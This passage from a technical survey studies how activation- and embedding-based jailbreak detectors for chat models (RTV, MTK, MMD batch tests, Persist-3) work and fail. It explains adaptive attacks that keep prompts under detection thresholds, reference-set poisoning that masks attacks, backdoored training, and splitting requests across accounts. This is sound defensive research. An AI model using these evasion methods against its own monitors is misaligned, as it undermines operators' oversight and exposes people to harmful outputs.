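Contrastive scores do use harmful examples, so the lesson applies to them. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested Latent Guard, a margin based on cosine similarity:

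$$s(h)=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\big[\cos(h^\ell,\mu^\ell_{\text{harm}})-\cos(h^\ell,\mu^\ell_{\text{clean}})\big].$$

Mishra and colleagues compared the hidden state at the end of the user's instruction, at every layer, with the average states for harmful and harmless requests, and ranked prompts by the margin between the two. On prompts that were reworded, padded with persuasion or wrapped in jailbreak templates, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs ranked harm better than this margin in all 15 chat models. Hidden states taken just before the reply worked better than those at the end of the instruction, but they largely reflected whether the model was about to refuse.

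*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares a probe with a Mahalanobis margin on Llama-3.1-8B, each time leaving one collection out of the training data and testing on it. The margin raised fewer false alarms on all five purely benign collections, for example 7.3% against the probe's 17.4% on a company's emails. But it missed far more of the instructions hidden in emails and documents, and its overall accuracy was 76.0%, against 81.8% for the probe. A stricter threshold would produce the same pattern, and Fomin does not compare the two methods at equal false-alarm rates, so the experiment doesn't show that distances transfer better.

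Thresholds fail to transfer for one-class scores just as they do for probes, and one-class scores probably suffer more. Suppose again that clean prompts are Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, so their squared Mahalanobis distance averages 4,096. A threshold for 1% false alarms lies at about 4,310. If the mean of the clean prompts shifts by a fifth of a standard deviation in every direction, which would be hard to notice in any one of them, the average squared distance rises by $4{,}096\times0.2^2\approx164$ and the detector flags about 30% of clean prompts. A probe that responded to only one of those directions would flag at most 1.7%.

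The 30% figure is only an illustration, because real changes in traffic are less evenly spread and real hidden states are not Gaussian. Still, MTK raised more false alarms than the probe on three of the four chat models tested by Tehabsim and colleagues. JailDAM is a more extreme case, because its reconstruction error made harmless medical questions look slightly more suspicious than attacks.

### Controls for a fair test

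Harmful and clean test prompts should match in topic, genre and length. Otherwise a detector can score well by recognising tweets, as T3 may have done. Fomin identified which collection a prompt came from with 89% accuracy using the last layer's hidden states, so a detector could exploit plenty of information about the source. A quick check is to test whether the same score separates two *harmless* collections. If its AUROC is far from 0.5, the score responds to something other than harm. Scoring the harmful and clean prompts by length alone, or by word frequencies, shows how much of the result can be achieved without a language model's representation.

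Matched prompts give a poor estimate of the false-alarm rate in use, because real traffic isn't matched. That rate has to be measured on clean prompts from sources that are in neither the reference set nor the calibration set. An operator with ten clean collections can easily adapt Fomin's procedure by building the reference set and threshold from nine, counting how many prompts from the tenth the detector flags, and repeating this for each collection. The ten rates should be reported separately, since an average can hide a high rate on one collection. In Fomin's test, the probe flagged 0.4% of Dolly but 17.4% of the emails. If the held-out collections are more unusual than the operator's traffic, these rates will be too high, so a sample of actual traffic is better.

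An evaluation should report recall separately for each kind of attack, at a false-alarm rate of 1% or less, along with the false-alarm rate measured on the sources tested. When Tehabsim and colleagues limited false alarms to 1%, none of the four detectors based on model internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any chat model. Comparisons between detectors also need equal false-alarm rates. Fomin found that one probe's best threshold, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the collection, so comparing detectors at their default settings is a poor way to tell which ranks prompts better.

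A chat model's own refusals are another baseline, because they require nothing extra. Mishra and colleagues counted how many benign prompts each model refused, then set the detector's threshold so that it flagged the same number of benign prompts. At that false-alarm rate, a detector using the hidden state just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while refusals caught 32%. Part of this gain came from replies that refused or hedged in wording the automatic labelling had missed.

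## When an attacker can shape the representation

Most of the tests described so far used attacks that nobody had designed with the detector in mind. An adaptive attacker looks for harmful prompts that the detector accepts, and whether any exist depends on two regions of the representation space. The detector accepts every prompt whose representation lies in

$$A=\{h : s(h)\le\tau\}.$$

Let $H$ be the set of representations of prompts that get a harmful answer from the protected model. An attacker can succeed if some prompt has a representation in both $A$ and $H$.

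Overlap between the representations of harmful and harmless prompts is hard to rule out, because many prompts have nearly the same vector and that vector doesn't determine the answer. A separate embedding model may put a harmful prompt next to a harmless one because it was never trained to tell them apart. The chat model's own hidden states can overlap too. A transformer generates each token of its answer using vectors from every position and layer of the prompt. A score that uses only the last token at one layer ignores nearly all of these vectors, so two prompts can match there and still get different answers.

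An attacker can also choose which part of $H$ to draw prompts from. Suppose that 30% of the harmful prompts in a benchmark follow the same distribution as clean prompts. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector could catch up to 70.3% of the benchmark's harmful prompts, but only 1% of the attacks from someone who used only prompts that follow the clean distribution.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves the overlap argument for detectors that learn from a single class of clean data, using a standard neural network or a score with a threshold. If some of the unfamiliar distributions they might face overlap with the clean one, no learning method can get close to the lowest possible error on all of them, because clean examples can't show how many of the points in the overlap will be harmful. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*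 (2025) adds that learning can be impossible even without overlap. Both results are about guarantees for every possible distribution, so they don't predict how often a particular detector will fail.

### More dimensions leave more room

An attacker doesn't have to match clean prompts in thousands of dimensions at once, only to keep the prompt's score below the threshold. In the Gaussian example with 4,096 dimensions, clean prompts have an average squared Mahalanobis distance of 4,096, and the threshold for 1% false alarms is about 4,310. A typical clean point can therefore move $\sqrt{4{,}310-4{,}096}\approx14.6$ standard deviations at right angles to its displacement from the mean before the detector flags it. The same calculation gives 2.7 in two dimensions, so adding dimensions makes the score less sensitive to movement in any one of them.

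Since late 2024, researchers have evaded both distance scores and probes on hidden states while preserving the models' harmful behaviour, although evasion reduced performance on a harder task. *Revisiting JBShield* points out that some of those distance scores already used thousands of dimensions, so high dimensionality alone doesn't make a detector robust.

Distance-based detectors show the same weakness on other kinds of data. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on AI agents that monitor machinery, tested a Mahalanobis detector on sensor readings. The detector stopped every reading altered by a fixed attack, with a 1.9% loss in performance on clean readings, but failed against an attacker who adapted to its threshold. On an image classifier, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis detection fell from 100% to 0% when the attacker accounted for the detector, and the attack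 still succeeded at least 99% of the time. Prompts may be somewhat harder to adapt because they consist of whole tokens, which can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts as pixels and sensor readings can.

### Three positions for an attacker

The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes what an attacker controls from what the attacker knows. Three kinds of control matter most for a distance detector.

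| The attacker controls | What the attacker can change | What remains trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Where the new point lies | The reference set, threshold and model |
| Part of the reference data | The accepted region | The model |
| The model's training | Where every prompt's point lies | A separate embedding model from another source |

Anyone with access to a chat service controls the prompt. They can also influence the reference data fairly easily if the operator collects it from live traffic, which is otherwise the best source of calibration prompts.

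Attackers who control training are rarer but harder to counter, because they could train the model to give certain harmful prompts the same representations as clean ones. The detector would then miss those prompts even if every stored prompt were genuine and every distance correct. This risk is a reason to consider a separate embedding model even where hidden states work better. Such attacks don't always succeed, though, since Min and colleagues' layerwise detector caught most of the backdoor triggers they tested.

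The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, advises caution with outside models unless their developers can certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. This certification doesn't rule out compromised data that the developer hasn't discovered.

### How planted points hide an attack

Outliers in a reference set can distort its mean and covariance so much that the same outliers no longer look unusual. Statisticians call this *masking*. Suppose 1,000 clean points have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 along some axis. A new prompt at 10 has a Mahalanobis distance of 10. Now suppose the reference set also contains 50 planted points at 10. The mean moves to 0.48 and the variance rises to 5.49, so the distance falls to

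$$\frac{10-0.48}{\sqrt{5.49}}\approx4.1.$$

The 50 planted points barely move the mean and hide the attack mostly by increasing the variance. With $n$ clean and $m$ planted points, the distance at the planted position stays below $\sqrt{n/m}$, which is 4.5 here, however far out that position is.

The effect is worse in many dimensions. In the 4,096-dimensional example, a prompt that is 10 standard deviations from the mean in one direction but otherwise ordinary has about a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold. Planting the same share of points lowers that chance to about 1.5%, hardly more than for a clean prompt.

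Masking is mathematically the same as Feng and colleagues' remedy for false alarms on Swahili, except that they added harmless conversations. An attack is even easier to mask when the detector uses nearest-neighbour scores, because $k$ planted points near the attack are enough, however large the reference set is.

### Robust estimation

The Minimum Covariance Determinant (MCD), which Robust Density Estimation also uses, counters masking by fitting the mean and covariance to the most compact part of the data. If MCD keeps 75% of the 1,050 points, it leaves out the 50 planted ones, and the prompt at 10 again has a distance of about 10.

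*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) compares ordinary Mahalanobis distance with the MCD version on 59 Italian wines. Using two chemical measurements, the ordinary distance showed three mild outliers, while the MCD version clearly showed eight. Using all 13 measurements, seven wines stood out under the MCD version, and the ordinary distance flagged none of them.

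The *breakdown value* of an estimate is the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to make the estimate useless. A single point can ruin an ordinary mean if it is far enough away. For the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), the breakdown value is about 25% if the method keeps three quarters of the data, and can be almost 50% if it keeps half. Below that share, planted points can still shift the estimate, but only by a limited amount.

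This protection requires more data. When MCD keeps half the points, its variance estimates in ten dimensions are 20.5% as efficient as ordinary ones on clean Gaussian data, so it needs about five times as many points for the same precision. Recomputing the estimates from every point that the first step did not identify as an outlier raises the efficiency to 82%. Hubert and colleagues also recommend at least five points per dimension, or more than 20,000 prompts for a 4,096-dimensional hidden state. Reducing the number of dimensions first is therefore more practical.

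MCD can't distinguish planted prompts from rare but legitimate ones. It would probably exclude Feng and colleagues' 20 Swahili conversations too, and the false alarms would return. An operator who uses robust estimation therefore needs another way to include small groups of users, such as a separate, checked reference set for each language.

### Keeping control of the reference data

Some detectors continually update their reference data to follow changes in traffic. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector that flags anything more than a distance $r$ from the mean of recent data. If the detector keeps only a fixed number of points, the number of planted points an attacker needs grows in proportion to how far the mean must be moved. If it keeps every point, that number grows exponentially, but the detector adapts poorly to legitimate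 changes.

Limiting the attacker's share of traffic gives much better protection. Suppose that a share $\nu$ of the points comes from the attacker and that the detector learns only from points it accepts. Each planted point then lies at most $r$ from the current mean, while honest points pull the mean back towards its original position. The two effects balance when the mean has moved by

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\,r.$$

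An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the mean by about $0.05r$ on average, and the limit rises to $r$ for one who controls half. This assumes that the detector accepts all honest points. If it starts rejecting them, they no longer pull the mean back, so Kloft and Laskov also analyse a limit on the false-alarm rate. An operator can limit the attacker's share of traffic by capping how many prompts each account contributes, and can enforce the false-alarm limit by stopping updates when false alarms rise.

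*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) measured how contamination of a benign query pool affects detection. Its detector compares groups of queries with the pool to find customers who are trying to copy a language model. When attackers' queries made up 1% of the pool, the detector still caught every group that consisted only of such queries, but detection of groups with 5% attack queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. At 5% or 10% contamination, clean groups also began to look anomalous because the pool itself mixed benign and attack queries.

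People can clean the data by checking the prompts with the highest scores and removing only confirmed attacks. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* found that this improves detection with as few as 50 labels. Removing the highest-scoring prompts without checking them also removes unusual clean ones, which pushes the false-alarm rate above its target. But the method assumes that contamination is not adversarial. If an attacker planted prompts with ordinary scores, people would not check them.

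Records of where each prompt came from don't depend on its score. The NSA guidance recommends cryptographic hashes to detect altered data, digital signatures for each revision, and an append-only log. These measures can't detect a malicious prompt that arrived through a normal account, because its hash and signature would be valid. But an operator who later identifies the account can use the records to remove all its contributions and rebuild the reference set.

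### Representation Trajectory Verification

Clean reference data don't stop attackers who control only the prompt. A detector needs a score that these attackers can't easily keep low while still getting a harmful answer. Derya and Sunar propose one, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), in *Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026).

RTV measures hidden states only along the *refusal direction*, the difference between a model's average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. Earlier research had linked this direction to whether a chat model refuses. RTV works in four steps:

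1. Compute the refusal direction $r^\ell$ at layers 18, 25 and 32 of Llama-3-8B, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.
2. For a new prompt, compute $\cos(r^\ell,h_i^\ell)$ at these three layers for each of the last five tokens. The resulting 15 numbers form the prompt's fingerprint $f$.
3. Compute the Mahalanobis distance from $f$ to the average harmless fingerprint and to the average harmful one, with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, and take the smaller:
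$$M=\min\{D_{\text{harmless}}(f),\,D_{\text{harmful}}(f)\}.$$
4. Flag the prompt if $M$ exceeds the 95th percentile of scores on the calibration prompts.

Like AdaptiveGuard, RTV flags only prompts that resemble neither group. It leaves plain harmful requests to the chat model, which is supposed to refuse them. RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks.

Derya and Sunar give two reasons why RTV should be hard to evade. First, a prompt has to match the clean pattern at several layers and positions, and changing one layer gives only limited control over later ones. In their plots, prompts designed to evade an earlier detector, JBShield, had similarities near zero at layer 18 but moved back towards the harmful group by layer 32. Second, they argue that avoiding refusal conflicts with looking harmless. This is less convincing, because in the same plots harmful prompts have strongly negative similarities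 and harmless ones mostly positive. Moving a prompt away from those the model refuses would therefore usually also move it towards the harmless ones.

The small number of dimensions may also help the detector. In a 15-dimensional Gaussian, a typical clean point can move 3.9 standard deviations at right angles to the line joining it to the mean before it crosses the threshold for 1% false alarms, compared with 14.6 in 4,096 dimensions.

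On 164 prompts designed to evade JBShield, RTV had an AUROC of 0.99, and using layer 18 alone gave almost the same AUROC. RTV caught all of the prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate and 81% at 1%. But these prompts had inspired RTV's design, so this was not an independent test.

Derya and Sunar then tested attackers who knew everything about RTV, including its calibration statistics and threshold. The better of two attacks got harmful answers past RTV for 7 of 100 requests. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 14%. The reported 53.4% success rate for the attack on JBShield is based on only the 88 of 100 requests for which the attack produced a prompt. Over all 100 requests, the rate is 47%.

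The attack on RTV took an average of 514.5 steps per request, 13 times as many as the attack on JBShield. This average largely reflects failed attempts that ran to the limit of 600 steps; successful ones took an average of 181. The gap was wider in total steps per success, with an attacker needing roughly 90 times as many against RTV as against JBShield.

The 7% figure is not a worst case, because both fully informed attacks added optimised strings of characters to the request rather than rewriting it in natural wording. RTV missed 42% of 50 prompts from PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a request in natural wording, even though PAIR was not designed to evade RTV. It also missed 28% of prompts from AutoDAN, which also produces readable text. Some of the missed prompts may not have got harmful answers, but an informed attacker would presumably start from attacks like these.

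RTV caught every Zulu and Base64 attack, but the harmless test prompts were all ordinary instructions from Alpaca. It may also flag harmless prompts in Zulu. All the experiments used Llama-3-8B. None applied the adaptive attacks to a single-layer version of RTV, so it is unclear how much the additional layers contribute to its robustness.

### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, replace distances with ranks. Their detector is MTK, which Tehabsim and colleagues later re-tested. It stores the last-token hidden states of 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts at every layer, then scores a new prompt in three steps:

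1. At each layer, sort all 1,600 stored prompts by their distance from the new one.
2. Find the ten nearest benign prompts and average their positions in this order. If the ten nearest prompts overall are benign, the average is 5.5. If ten malicious prompts are closer than any benign one, it is at least 15.5.
3. Pass the list of averages, one per layer, to an isolation forest trained on benign prompts. An isolation forest splits data at random and treats points that become separated after few splits as outliers.

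The argument for MTK is that a jailbreak contains a malicious request but has to make the model treat it as acceptable. It should therefore lie near malicious prompts at some layers and near benign ones at others, while a benign prompt stays near other benign prompts at every layer. An attacker would have to imitate the benign pattern at every layer. Moving closer to benign prompts doesn't improve the ranks if malicious prompts remain closer.

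Ranks also change in jumps, so an attacker can't follow their gradient. As with LAROUSSE, this makes the search less convenient but doesn't shrink the accepted region. Ranks even enlarge the region in one respect, because a prompt far from every stored example gets a perfect rank if the benign examples are slightly closer than the malicious ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK and four other detectors that use a model's internal signals, each against an attack adapted to it. The table shows the share of attacks caught, with thresholds set for about 5% false alarms, and the estimated share of attempts that were both harmful and undetected.

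| Detector | Caught, Llama-2 | Caught, Vicuna | Harmful and undetected, Llama-2 | Harmful and undetected, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 0% | 78% | 90% |
| SaP | 0% | 0% | 62% | 92% |
| HSF | 28% | 0% | 48% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 0% | 50% | 81% |
| MTK | 76% | 85% | 17% | 13% |

MTK did far better than HiddenDetect, SaP and HSF, but the attacks on it were less direct. They had to target substitutes for MTK's ranks, while the attacks on the other three could target the detector's own score. An attack on MTK that used a better substitute might be more effective.

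The last two columns are also less certain than they look. Zhang and colleagues estimated the share of attacks that both got harmful answers and evaded MTK by multiplying the two separate shares, which is correct only if the two outcomes are independent. On Llama-2, 72% of attacks got harmful answers and MTK missed 24%, so the share that did both could be anywhere from 0% to 24%. In another of their 27 attack settings, the product was 18%, but the true share could have been as high as 38%.

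The tests may also have used few prompts. Almost all the detection rates for two of the three attacks on MTK are multiples of 1/21, such as 71%, 76%, 81% and 95%. This suggests about 21 prompts per setting, although the paper describes a test set with 500 adaptive attacks. If 76% means 16 out of 21, the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 89%.

Some of the test data may also have leaked into the reference set. All the jailbreaks were built from AdvBench requests, and about a third of the stored malicious prompts also came from AdvBench. AdvBench has only 520 requests, so about half of it may have been in the reference set. This probably doesn't explain most of MTK's success, because its AUROCs were 0.818 to 0.929 when the stored malicious prompts came only from another collection, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 when they came only from AdvBench. Those comparisons didn't include adaptive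 attacks.

On ordinary suffix attacks, Zhang and colleagues report 74% recall at a 1% false-alarm rate and 19% at 0.1%. Tehabsim and colleagues re-tested the method with a wider range of attacks and real users' messages and found much lower recall. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a prompt among benign neighbours at every layer and still produce a harmful answer. In that case, $A$ and $H$ would overlap in the space of rank trajectories.

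### Testing against an informed attacker

When developers fail to evade their own detector, they show only that the attacks they tried didn't work. They may also lack the time or motivation to keep improving an attack that would undermine their paper. NIST notes that many published defences did well against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones, and it calls for tests with strong adaptive attacks. Robust Density Estimation fits this pattern, since it detected many fewer attacks when they were stronger.

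The test should assume that the attacker knows the representation, scoring rule, reference set and threshold. This is plausible for detectors that use public models and public prompt collections. Kloft and Laskov make the same assumption, partly because an attacker can often observe traffic similar to the detector's training data. Results for less informed attackers are still useful if the paper reports them separately.

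The tester should also try several kinds of attack on each harmful request, including naturally worded ones, and count the request as a failure of the detector if any attack gets a harmful answer undetected. Averaging over attacks doesn't account for an attacker's ability to choose the best one. The tester should count these failures for each request instead of multiplying the average rate of harmful answers by the average rate of missed detections.

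The attacker's effort matters because a defence may only delay an attack. A graph of the attack's success against the number of steps would show whether success had levelled off when the test stopped. Running the same tests on simplified versions of the detector, such as RTV with one layer, would show which parts make it harder to evade.

Testers should report a detector's false-alarm rate on new clean data alongside its results against attacks. One detector in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* appeared to withstand adaptive attacks, but only because its threshold flagged 77% of new clean images. The threshold was set on the same images used to fit the detector.

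Ideally, people outside the development team would run the attacks, with access to the code and enough time to adapt to what they find. They would also need many more than 21 requests. Even if 100 attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be about 3%.

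## Testing batches and streams of prompts instead of single ones

Nearly all the scores described so far measure each prompt separately from the others that arrive with it (two of T3's statistics are the main exception). This discards information, because prompts can look ordinary one by one and still be unusual together. Suppose a service gets questions on 1,000 topics in roughly equal numbers. A batch of 1,500 prompts should then contain one or two on any given topic. If 40 of them are about the same topic, the mix of topics has changed, even though each of the 40 is a question the service gets every day.

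Testing a batch can also reveal shifts too small to detect in a single prompt. Suppose clean prompts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, while attack prompts have a mean of 1. A single prompt at 1 is unremarkable, since 16% of clean prompts lie beyond it. But if a tenth of a batch of 1,500 are attacks, the batch mean is about 0.1. The mean of 1,500 clean prompts typically varies by only 0.026 by chance, so the shift is nearly four times as large.

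### Maximum mean discrepancy

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of points could plausibly come from the same distribution. Here, one set contains clean reference prompts and the other is the batch being tested. The test measures the difference between the sets as one number and compares it with the values that pairs of clean batches produce by chance. For example, it can pool two sets of equal size and count how often a point's nearest neighbour comes from its own set, which happens about half the time if the distributions are the same. *ASK-NN* (2026) develops a nearest-neighbour test for text.

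A more common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues described in detail in 2012. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two vectors. The usual one is $k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. For $m$ reference vectors $x_i$ and $n$ batch vectors $y_j$, the estimate is

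$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

This is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average similarity within the batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If the set and the batch come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero.

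MMD is also a distance between two means, but in a much larger space into which the kernel implicitly maps every point (*AgentProv*, 2026). With a suitable kernel, including the one above, the true distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The test can therefore respond to a tight clump of prompts in the middle of the clean region, which would hardly move an ordinary mean.

For example, suppose the average similarity is 0.3 between two clean prompts, 0.6 between two attack prompts, and 0.3 between an attack prompt and a clean one. On average, an attack prompt is as similar to the reference set as a clean prompt is, but a batch of attacks has an $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ of $0.3+0.6-2\times0.3=0.3$. If attacks make up only a share $\rho$ of the batch, the distance between the means is multiplied by $\rho$ and its square by $\rho^2$. $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is therefore 0.003 with 10% attacks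 and 0.00075 with 5%.

### Finding customers who copy a model

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* uses MMD to detect customers who send a model many queries and train a copy on its answers. These queries are hard to recognise individually. Mahalanobis distance separated them from normal ones with an AUROC of only 0.701, and DATE, a detector of anomalous text, scored 0.495.

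The detector embeds the queries in a window of 1,500, computes $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ against 20 batches of past benign queries, and averages the results. The threshold is the 95th percentile of scores from comparing two benign batches, so calibration needs no examples of attacks. The table shows the share of windows flagged in tests on 14 pairings of attack queries with normal ones. For comparison, it includes a version of Mahalanobis distance adapted to windows.

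| Attack queries in the window | MMD | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Mahalanobis distance caught more attacks when they made up the smallest shares of traffic, but it also raised far more false alarms, and the paper doesn't compare the two methods at the same false-alarm rate. Four older detectors improved by 23 to 44 percentage points, averaged over the attack shares, when they also flagged windows with unusually low scores. Attack traffic can therefore look more typical than normal traffic, and a detector that flags only large distances would miss it.

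A false-alarm rate of 0.3% is surprisingly low for a threshold at the 95th percentile, probably because each calibration score comes from a single comparison, while a window's score averages 20 comparisons and so varies less. The rate is also based on less data than it seems. The benign test windows, 50 per pairing, came from a fifth of each normal collection. One collection, BoolQ, has fewer than 16,000 questions in all, so its windows must overlap heavily.

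Real windows may also cause more false alarms because real prompts arrive in clumps, whereas the calibration batches were drawn at random from a pool. For example, one person asks ten questions about the same novel, or a whole class gets the same homework. An operator should therefore calibrate on actual past windows. Even then, a harmless change in traffic can trigger an alarm. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) criticizes two-sample tests in general for this. It proposes computing outlier scores for both samples and testing whether the new sample is substantively worse, instead of whether it is different.

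Attack queries in the reference data can also hide an attack completely. When attack queries made up 10% of the benign pool, the detector flagged none of the windows that also contained 10% attack queries.

The detector flags a window but does not identify which queries are responsible. An operator could rank the queries by how much more similar they are to the rest of the window than to the reference set, but a harmless group of similar queries would also rank high.

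### Tests that look for the difference

MMD uses a fixed kernel, so it spreads its sensitivity over the whole space. An adaptive test instead searches for the regions where the batch and the reference differ most. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) applies such a test to a language model's hidden states. The test needs only an attack-free reference, and on the llama3-jailbreaks dataset it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

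Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, show how such a test can work. Their method, SPARKER, fits a function $f$ to a reference set $R$ and a batch $B$ by minimising

$$L=w\sum_{x\in R}\big(e^{f(x)}-1\big)-\sum_{x\in B}f(x),$$

where $w$ corrects for the different sizes of the two sets. The best possible $f$ is the logarithm of how much denser the batch is than the reference at each point. SPARKER builds $f$ from a handful of Gaussian bumps, which start wide and become narrower as they move towards regions where the two sets differ. The test statistic is $-2L$, and Grosso and colleagues calibrated it by repeating the whole fit on 300 anomaly-free batches.

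One experiment used batches of 1,000 lines of verse, most from Dante's *Divine Comedy* and the rest imitations written by Llama-3-70B. At a 5% false-alarm rate, SPARKER detected nearly all batches in which 5% of the lines were imitations, at least five times as many as MMD, nearest-neighbour tests or any of the other methods. The imitations were detectable because the model repeated itself. Many of the highest-scoring lines opened with the same phrase, "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), which never occurs in the *Comedy*. Chat traffic is much more varied than a single poem, so batches in which 5% of the prompts are jailbreaks would probably be harder to detect.

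Because $f$ has a value at every point, SPARKER can also score and rank individual items. In a test with photographs, a cutoff on this score caught 92.5% of pictures from an unfamiliar "striped" category and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the others. If 1% of the pictures were unfamiliar, slightly fewer than half of the flagged pictures would be unfamiliar. The familiar pictures it flagged also had stripes, so the score is better for choosing what to review than for concluding that a particular item is unfamiliar.

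The ICML test likewise returns features that show where the attack signal lies in the hidden states. These features split the jailbreaks into two nearly orthogonal groups, direct requests and requests with scaffolding around them. The same split appears in benign prompts, so it probably reflects how people phrase requests more than whether the requests are harmful. A reviewer who used one of these features to search for attacks would therefore also find harmless prompts.

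### When a stream matches no known attack

A detector can also use known attacks as its reference. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, start from a stream of attack prompts and test whether any known attack method explains it. Their detector, Persist-3, works on the protected model's hidden states:

1. Reduce each hidden state to at most 32 dimensions and compute its squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of each known attack method.
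2. Turn each distance into a conformal p-value $p_k$, by ranking it among held-out prompts from attack method $k$.
3. For each method, average $-\log p_k$ over the last ten prompts.
4. Take the smallest of these averages, which belongs to the method that fits best.
5. Raise an alarm if this number stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

If a known method produced the prompts, $-\log p_k$ for that method averages about 1. The threshold in one set of tests was 2.39. A single prompt with a p-value of 0.05 is weak evidence, since one in 20 prompts from a known method has a p-value that low. Over ten such prompts, $-\log p_k$ averages 3.0, above the threshold. Requiring three consecutive crossings of the threshold prevents many false alarms, so the threshold can be lower. In short streams, this raised detection from 37.6% to 46.6% under the same limits on false alarms.

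Qian and colleagues used four chat models and eleven attack methods, holding out one method at a time. They tested detection on streams of 1,000 prompts that switched halfway from a known method to the held-out one. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of these switches, with a 95% interval from 33.5% to 62.7%. It raised no false alarms in 1,835 streams from a single known method, and it raised alarms in 0.6% of streams that switched between two known methods. A version that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8% of switches to a held-out method, also with no false alarms on single-method streams.

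The more a new attack method differed from the most similar known one, the better it was detected (correlation 0.98). Missing an attack similar to a known one does less harm if the existing defence already stops both.

These streams contained only attacks. Ordinary prompts don't resemble any known attack method either, so Persist-3 would probably raise an alarm on normal traffic. It therefore needs another detector in front of it to pick out likely attacks, and any harmless prompts which that detector flagged by mistake would look like a new attack method.

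Persist-3 responds to an alarm by sending every later prompt in the stream to stricter review, without identifying the prompt that caused the alarm. In a replay with Llama-2, this raised the share of otherwise successful attacks that the system intercepted from 39.7% to 47.1% when used alongside MTK, and from 30.4% to 37.4% alongside Prompt Guard 2, a guard model. Both gains depend on the assumption that the stricter review always prevents the harmful answer.

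### Delay and storage

A batch test can raise an alarm only after enough prompts have arrived, and by then the model may have answered most of them. This delay is tolerable for model extraction, because the attacker needs many answers to copy a model and the alarm can come before they have enough, but a single answer may be enough for a jailbreak. Shorter windows reduce the delay but also lower the detection rate. On five of the 14 pairings, when 10% of the queries in a window were attacks, the MMD detector caught 93.6% of 1,500-query windows but only 4.8% of 100-query windows. Persist-3 bases each decision on 12 prompts, but its window contains only attacks.

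The vectors for a window of 1,500 prompts take up only 2.3 megabytes, at 384 numbers per prompt and four bytes per number. But finding out what caused an alarm requires reading the prompts, so the operator must keep their text as well. If 5% of a window is an attack, the other 1,425 prompts are harmless, and many may be private. *Failing Loudly* (2018), an early study of two-sample tests on learned representations, aimed to identify the samples most responsible for a shift, which would reduce how much a reviewer has to read.

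### Accounts and dilution

An operator can test each account separately so that other customers' prompts don't mask an attack. The MMD detector caught every window that consisted only of attack queries. Testing by account works less well if the attacker uses several accounts and the operator can't connect them. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences under strict limits on how many harmless requests each could block, and every one either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded the limits. Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defence needs additional measures, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for creating new ones.

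Other defences that remember past queries have had similar trouble. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) introduced a monitor that looks for harmful groups of queries across many separate conversations, but attacks that split a task into harmless-looking parts could often still get past it. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, found that clustering-based defences stop most standard iterative attacks but are insufficient against attackers who adapt to them.

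Accumulating evidence across prompts helps only if attack prompts score higher than harmless ones on average. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examined a monitor that adds up signs of harm over a conversation. The monitor missed 2,220 of 2,526 successful jailbreaks (88%) and flagged more than one in seven clean conversations. Accumulation failed because the attack turns scored about the same as harmless ones.

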